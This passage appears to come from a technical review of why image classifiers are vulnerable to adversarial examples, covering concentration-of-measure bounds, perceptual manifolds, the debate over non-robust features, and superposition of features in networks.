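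The exact values of λ are uncertain. A box with nonzero volume needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers used flips, rotations, crops and other edits to expand each class to at least 30,000 images. Some classes started with only 300, and edited copies of those may cover less space than the full class would. Even so, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to apply, so the bound cannot explain why the same networks became easier to attack at higher resolutions. The study also did not establish that the classes were well separated, so it does not show that a robust classifier exists.

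One version of the concentration argument still works for images with added noise, because the noise is spread evenly in a way that natural images are not. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) used an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the copies made by adding noise of standard deviation σ to a CIFAR-10 image. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, although the noise has a typical length of 55σ. This links errors on noisy images to adversarial examples near them, but it does not guarantee an error near the original image.

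Other proofs concern the network's weights instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, any constant depth and no limit on width. The proof relies on concentration of measure among rotations. It does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

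### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli shifted attention from the data to the regions that networks assign to each class. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" can include noise that no person would call a cat. They argued that these manifolds extend in so many directions that every image lies close to the manifold of every class.

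To sample a perceptual manifold, they started with an image of uniform random noise, followed the gradient that raised confidence in the class, and stopped once confidence passed the threshold. They then measured the samples' participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of input values and each λ is now the variance of the samples along one of their principal axes. If the samples vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. If one axis dominates, the ratio is close to 1. Variances of 10, 1 and 1, for instance, give 1.4.

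| Network | Input values | Perceptual manifold | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

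For the ImageNet networks, the confidence threshold was 80%. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, has no fixed classes, so the researchers instead required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of meaningless letters produced a region with about the same dimension as the real phrases did, so the high dimension does not depend on the model having learned the concept. Natural photographs score only about 0.3 against vague phrases, so these regions exclude most of the pictures CLIP handles in practice.

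Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy generally had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, although nobody had trained them to lower the dimension. Random noise images were also further from the lower-dimensional manifolds, with squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. These came from the classes with the lowest dimension, such as deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140) in one network. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same relationship between dimension and robustness.

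### Distance to an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues used a simple model to explain why dimension should affect distance. Replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and is completely flat in the rest. Choose its centre and an image independently and uniformly from the cube. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is approximately

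(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid.

The 6 comes from the variance of a uniform value between 0 and 1, which is 1/12. The difference between two such independent values has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid cannot extend towards the image in any of the D − d flat directions, so each adds the full 1/6 to the expected squared distance. Across the other d directions combined, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

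With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. With d = 3,060, only 12 flat directions remain, and the term falls to 12/6 = 2. Reaching a thin region requires changing almost every coordinate of the image. The term is smaller for an extended region because the region contains points close to the image along nearly every direction.

The second term depends on both size and dimension, so high dimension brings a region close to other images only if the region is also large. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for thin ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives about 13 at d = 3,060 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its narrow directions. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional one.

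The simulation also does not reproduce adversarial examples of the usual size. A squared distance of 50 corresponds to a perturbation of length about 7, but the standard CIFAR-10 limit allows at most 1.74.

### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The ellipsoid model changes dimension while keeping the range of radii fixed, so within the model the effect of dimension is causal. The comparison of 18 networks shows only a correlation. Many of the robust networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes outputs less sensitive to the input. This lower sensitivity could by itself raise robust accuracy and make the search from noise travel further, even if dimension were not the cause.

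One network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet the dimension of its perceptual manifolds ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while some of its class regions still extend in nearly every direction.

The measurement also depends on the starting noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, and the results for standard networks are almost identical to these. The search stops when the network becomes confident, which takes very little change to the noise in standard networks, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation. Robust networks require larger changes, which replace more of the noise with patterns the network has learned. The fixed confidence threshold adds to this difference, since robust CIFAR-10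 networks usually have only 60% to 70% confidence in test images they classify correctly.

Salvatore and colleagues also started searches from natural images. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances were closely correlated across networks. This supports the finding that standard networks' class regions are near almost every image. The researchers did not report the dimension of the samples found from natural images. Natural images vary in few directions and a standard network needs only a small change, so the participation ratio of these samples would probably be far below 3,060. The high figure is therefore partly a result of starting from noise.

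Comparing 3,060 with 10 has a further problem, because the figure of 10 describes a collection of natural photographs, not every image that a person would accept as a cat. Strictly, the set of all such images has the full 3,072 dimensions, since a cat photograph with faint noise in any direction still shows a cat. Every perceptual manifold, including those of robust networks, also has 3,072 dimensions in this sense. Confidence changes continuously, so an image above the threshold can vary slightly in every direction and stay above it.

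Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the opposite relationship using another method. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, they estimated the dimension of confident regions by cutting through input space with random flat slices of different dimensions, and their more robust models had higher-dimensional regions. Both results can be correct, because this study measured robustness to corrupted data instead of adversarial attacks, but "dimension" also depends on how researchers measure it. A more direct test of the class-region view would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions, without using adversarial examples, and check whether their robust accuracy rises.

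## The feature explanation: models use predictive patterns that people do not see

Geometry can describe how close an image is to a decision boundary, but not which patterns in the image the network responds to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these patterns do predict the correct label on new images, although people do not notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. In this view, a network is vulnerable because it has learned to predict labels accurately without having to rely on the patterns people use.

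### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They shift and scale f so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and with E for the average over the data, the definitions are:

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
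- A useful feature is robust if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each the sum of a faint signal, 0.05·y, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single value matches the label only 52% of the time. The sign of the sum of all the values matches it 99.7% of the time, because the signals add up to 154 while the noise typically adds up to only 55. Scaled to a variance of 1, this sum has a usefulness of 0.94. But an attacker who changes each value by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can move the sum by 307. The average of y·f(x) then drops to −0.94, so the feature points to the wrong class.

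Training for accuracy encourages a network to use non-robust features, because the loss falls whenever the network picks up another predictive pattern, whether or not a person could see it or an attacker could reverse it. Training does not favor ears or a tail over other patterns that are equally predictive. Under adversarial training, relying on non-robust features no longer lowers the loss, because the perturbations make those features point to the wrong label.

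### A training set rebuilt from robust features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then trained a network in the ordinary way. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on PGD perturbations with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
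2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random.
3. Alter the second image over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it much as it does to x.
4. Give the altered image the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the altered images, without any attacks.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so features that the robust network ignores should be useless in the new training set. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another set using an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. They tested every network on the original test images.

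| Training method and images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the images used in ordinary training raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget, so the training data affect how vulnerable a network becomes. The new network was still much less robust than the one used as the filter, partly because filtered images differ from real ones. When filtering started from noise instead of random images, robust accuracy was 62.5% on filtered test images and 48.3% on the original ones.

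Later tests in the max norm were less favourable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured a robust accuracy of only 12% in one case, using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a robust accuracy of 42% at 3/255 but 2% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 62% at 8/255.

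Crawford and colleagues then used the new network as the filter. The resulting images resembled the control images more than the robust ones, which suggests that the network had learned non-robust features again. Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones, which a network can learn separately in ordinary training. If so, filtering the images cannot fully isolate robust features.

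### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own to classify natural images:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so the target for every dog is "frog".
2. Use PGD to perturb the image until an ordinarily trained network assigns it to the target class. The Euclidean budget is 0.5, or about two steps on an 8-bit scale if spread evenly over the image.
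3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, every image in the second version has the wrong label. A network that learned what people see would label dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The network trained on the version with random targets reached 63.3%.

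Ilyas and colleagues got similar results with nine groups of ImageNet classes and a budget of 3. Accuracy was 64.4% with fixed targets and 87.9% with random ones. Dogs make up more than half of the original classes in those groups, so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

The result is surprising because, with fixed targets, every training image labelled "frog" was a dog with a perturbation too faint for people to notice. Since the new network still recognised real frogs, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also appear in images of real frogs.

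This rules out the idea that such perturbations are only accidents of the attacked network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained why in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). If the attacked network had relied on a pattern that does not help classify natural images, the new network would have learned the same useless pattern from the perturbations and failed on the test set. For the same reason, overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, since patterns that fit only the training images do not help with new ones.

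A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network classified 5.8% of the test images correctly. It gave 65.5% of them the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, so it had learned the visible content. That share was 16.2% when the perturbations came from the ordinary network.

### Two Gaussian clouds

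Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. The inputs of two classes form Gaussian clouds with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

If the directions vary independently, each direction's weight is its entry in μ divided by its variance. A direction in which the classes barely differ can therefore get a large weight if inputs vary even less along it.

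With a centre of (1, 0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, the weights are 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The classifier is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.12 from each centre. A classifier that used only the first direction would have its boundary at a distance of 1, but would be only 84% accurate. The boundary tilts sharply, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new inputs instead of resulting from overfitting.

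Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget finds the same centres but replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the two weights become almost equal, the boundary moves out to 0.77, and accuracy drops to 86%. Robustness does not always cost accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe another dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one.

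Results for Gaussian data may not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proved that a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on a simple Gaussian problem even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker. This does not happen on the photo dataset CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelling result with their own code.

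Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then constructed adversarial examples for which the relabelling experiment fails. To push an image x′ towards a wrong class t on a network f, his attack minimises

loss(f, x′, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here y is the true label, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained from different starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other networks' answers correct. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded against f on 98.6% of images. A newly trained network gave the target label to 0.8% of these images, compared with 52.1% of those made with ordinary PGD.

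Nakkiran relabelled these images with fixed targets and trained a new network on them. The network classified 2.5% of normal test images correctly and assigned the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs in one network.

His figures for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result. With max-norm perturbations, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%. The non-robust features still helped, but the network relied more on visible content. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with a small Euclidean budget. Which patterns a network relies on more depends on the attack used to make its training images.

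Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable when the data contain no non-robust features. Each image was all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 and a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A linear classifier could withstand any max-norm perturbation of up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels forced the network's output to change sharply near ordinary images. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

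Real datasets also contain wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several in MNIST and CIFAR and identified them as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, though removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing bugs will not be enough, because networks will remain vulnerable as long as they use non-robust features. This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but the relabelling experiment supports it.

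### Other readings of the relabelling result

One objection was that the perturbations might also contain traces of robust features. With random targets, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the assigned label, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a correlation that a new network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random-target images, but only 6.8% when trained on the fixed-target ones, which is worse than guessing. Leakage could explain a sizeable part of the 63.3% accuracy from random targets, but there is no sign that it contributed to the 43.7% from fixed targets, so the fixed-target result is stronger evidence for the feature explanation.

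In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 CIFAR-10 training images it misclassified, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, and that training on them is a form of distillation (training one model on another's answers).

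Engstrom and colleagues answered that distillation can pass on useful features only if the first network's errors depend on them. If that network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, a second network trained on the wrong label can still learn that green suggests "frog". They added that the labels on Nakkiran's images also match the attacked network's answers, yet a network trained on those images learns nothing useful. Wallace's result helps explain how a network can learn from wrong labels, but it doesn't explain why one kind of perturbation works and the other fails. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another account, in which the perturbations encode overlapping combinations of useful circuits.

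The definition of a non-robust feature also drew criticism. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues conceded the point about the definition, but argued that such mixtures could not explain their fixed-target result, because the perturbation would reverse only the useless part and the new network would link the useful part with the wrong label.

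The two remaining comments were about what robust and non-robust networks learn. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treated non-robust features as one case of a wider problem: models relying on superficial correlations that may disappear when the data change. They pointed to networks that can classify images from high-frequency detail alone. Reiichiro Nakano found that adversarially trained networks are better at transferring the style of one picture to another, which suggests that their features are closer to what people see.

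### Later tests

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help with tasks other than predicting labels. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in three ways that need no labels: matching edited copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the result of using the same method on the original images. Training on the robust images gave at least 79% of the original accuracy under all three methods and under ordinary supervised training, while training on the non-robust images gave as little as 31%.

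Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not "real" features. Their standard for a real feature is stricter than the 2019 paper's, which required only that a feature predict the label. Their results show that non-robust features are only narrowly useful, but not that they are useless for classification.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks rely on features and how often on bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different starting weights and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average answer. They divided this change by the typical difference between the copies' answers to natural images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the copies' average answer, and a score of 1 means that it changed that answer as much as swapping in a natural image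 of the other class.

| Max-norm budget | Share of successful PGD attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network therefore exploited bugs at the smallest perturbation limit, while nearly all changed features at the standard limit. The method assumes that anything affecting all the copies is a feature of the data, but networks with the same design might also share a flaw.

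Another of their experiments supports the distinction between bugs and non-robust features. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average perturbation needed to change features stayed at 0.013. If the two were the same weakness, the method should have affected both.

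*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain non-robust features that help models make predictions. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. Patterns that raise average accuracy can thus also cause mistakes on images that no attacker has changed.

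People may see some of the patterns that mislead networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the right label much more often than chance.

### What the network responds to and how the changes add up

Ilyas and colleagues regarded the linear explanation as incomplete. They noted that some adversarial examples violate the linear approximation, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. But the two explanations mostly answer different questions, as Goh's analysis of linear features makes clear. Let f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x. Under a max-norm budget ε,

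robust usefulness = usefulness − ε·(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)/s

The last term is the sum from the 2014 argument divided by s. In the example with 3,072 values, this term is 1.88, which lowers the usefulness from 0.94 to −0.94.

The linear explanation shows why the last term can be large when every change is tiny. The 2014 paper left open why training chooses those weights. According to the feature explanation, it chooses them because they predict the label. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s fits both explanations, since the attack exploited the same weights that made the model accurate on ordinary digits.

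Neither the linear explanation nor the feature explanation implies the other. A strongly curved network could also depend on a fragile but predictive pattern, and Nakkiran's black and white squares show that a network can be fragile without such a pattern. The two explanations would conflict only if both were presented as complete. Near-linearity alone cannot explain why the robust training set made networks of the same design much harder to fool, because robustness also depends on the weights a network learns from the data.

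## The superposition explanation: features that share dimensions

The feature explanation concerns which patterns a network uses, while the superposition explanation concerns how the network stores them. According to the second, features share dimensions, so an attacker can shift the network's measure of one feature by slightly changing many others. The same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its dimensions.

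### More features than dimensions

The outputs of a layer with n units define a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as a floppy ear or a curved edge, corresponds to a direction in this space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies in that direction.

In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Some overlap is often unavoidable because a network uses more directions than it has dimensions. For example, the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

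In the simplest case, two features with nonnegative values a and b share one dimension, and the layer stores only a − b. If at most one feature is present, ReLU(a − b) recovers a and ReLU(b − a) recovers b. If both are present, they partly or wholly cancel. When each feature independently occurs in 10% of inputs, both occur together in only 1%. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

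The ReLU is essential for recovering two such features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce these arrangements. Their small network compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

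h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

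### The interference sum

To measure feature j, a later unit multiplies the layer's output h by the feature's direction vⱼ. If every direction has length 1 and feature i has the value aᵢ, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum covers every feature except j. The first term is the feature's true value, and the sum is called interference. The product vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles.

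Suppose 40 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and each occurs independently in 1% of natural inputs, with a value of 1 when it occurs. In 94% of inputs, at most one of the 40 is present, so the interference is at most 0.1. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.1 before the ReLU.

Now take an input that contains neither the target nor any of the 40 features, and let an attacker raise each of the 40 by 0.05. Each change contributes only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but together they contribute

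40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2

This is twice what the network subtracts, so it responds as if the target were faintly present.

The calculation uses the same sum as in 2014, w·δ, but replaces weights with overlaps and changes to pixels with changes to internal features. The superposition explanation also suggests that the small weights a network gives to so many irrelevant inputs are a by-product of compression.

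The effect of the overlaps also depends on the norm. If every feature, including the target, can change by up to 0.05, the overlaps increase the largest possible shift from 0.05 to 0.25, a factor of five. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of all the changes, the overlaps increase the largest possible shift by a factor of only √(1 + 40 × 0.1²), or about 1.18.

An attacker who alters an image can only change the features through the pixels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this happens in stages, as interference in each layer creates false feature values that cause more interference in the next. The sum alone does not prove that imperceptible pixel changes can start such a chain.

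### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues obtained the first experimental result by attacking their toy models with perturbations at most a tenth as long as the average input, measured by Euclidean length. On very sparse data, masked gradients made ordinary attacks unreliable, so they calculated the best attack on each feature from W and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times its original level and closely followed the number of stored features per dimension.

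Elhage and colleagues pointed out that more data might not remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited training data. This distinguishes the explanation from overfitting. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment using models that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data that ranged from dense, with every feature present in every input, to sparse, with each feature present in 10% of inputs. They then attacked the models with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise to keep the gradient from vanishing. Vulnerability generally increased with sparsity and with the number of features per dimension.

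The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored features in opposite pairs. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few small effects to add up.

Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argued that having fewer features present should make models harder to attack, so the change in data would hide the effect rather than create it. They also tested the reverse direction by comparing ordinary and adversarial training on data of the same sparsity. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the ordinarily trained model had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

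Many adversarially trained models were more robust than one would predict from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features also seems to matter.

### Which features adversarial training removes

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of toy model to connect this result with the feature explanation. If adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

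Elimadi divided 100 features into 30 "robust" ones, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinarily trained model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

The design makes this outcome likely. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's size, so ignoring a non-robust feature adds only 1/900 as much error as ignoring a robust one. The attacker could also change the input by several times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that image classifiers lose features for the same reason.

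### Measuring superposition in real networks

Researchers cannot directly count the features in a trained image classifier because nobody has a complete list of them, so they estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct each output of a layer by combining a few directions from a large learned collection. The directions in the collection are the estimates of the classifier's features.

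Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with Euclidean budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When each reconstruction could use the same number of directions, the error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features and less interference should be easier to reconstruct, and they knew of no other explanation. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment does not test for other influences on reconstruction error, so the connection between that error and interference is uncertain.

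In a second test, Gorton and Lewis counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active for each image. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for PGD images, as expected if attacks activate many overlapping features, but it was only 128 for FGSM images. They did not test random noise of the same size, so the results do not show that the extra activity is specific to adversarial examples.

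Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition.

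Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. Bereska and colleagues concluded that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them otherwise.

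This contradicts the simple prediction that a network must reduce superposition to become robust. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a network less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. The two studies also measured different things, and neither measured how much the features overlap. A network could store more features but arrange them so that fewer push in the same harmful direction.

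### Predicting attacks from class directions

Stevinson and colleagues did not need to estimate features because they studied a network's final layer, where the weights give each class's direction exactly. In their main toy task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input x into a shorter list of numbers h = Ex, where E is a matrix of weights, and then computes a score wᵢ·h for each class i, where wᵢ is that class's direction.

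To turn class s into class t, an attacker needs to raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation δ changes that difference by

(wₜ − wₛ)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The best perturbation of a fixed Euclidean length therefore points along Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). After training, the evidence for each class i changed h in nearly the same direction as wᵢ, so the best change to that evidence was proportional to wᵢ·(wₜ − wₛ).

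With three classes in two dimensions, changing the evidence for an unrelated class can help an attacker. Suppose class 1 points along (1, 0), class 2 points along (0, 1), and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, the formula gives 0, so changing its evidence does not help. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the formula gives −√2, so lowering its evidence helps class 2 overtake class 1. The best attack can therefore differ between networks with the same number of classes and dimensions.

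The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity with it (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0. But a close match is expected in a linear network, where the formula is the gradient of the score difference. The formula would hold even if the class directions did not overlap, so the match alone does not show that superposition is the cause.

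Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This result depends on an unusually simple task, in which a linear network with enough dimensions can follow the correct rule exactly. With the number of dimensions fixed at five, robust accuracy fell from 92% for 5 classes to 33.5% for 20. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so superposition may not explain the whole drop.

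Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict how far each class's score would move, and compared this with the effect of the pixel changes as estimated from the input gradients. They left out the original and final classes, whose scores the attack must change anyway. In one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

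The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions, and the attacks used a max-norm budget of 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Overlap | Correlation between predicted and measured effects | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
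| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted each attack's side effects better when the bottleneck was narrower. The same trend appeared with other datasets and network designs. It also appeared without a bottleneck when stronger regularisation made a network use fewer of its 384 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues use these arrangements of features to explain why attacks transfer between models.

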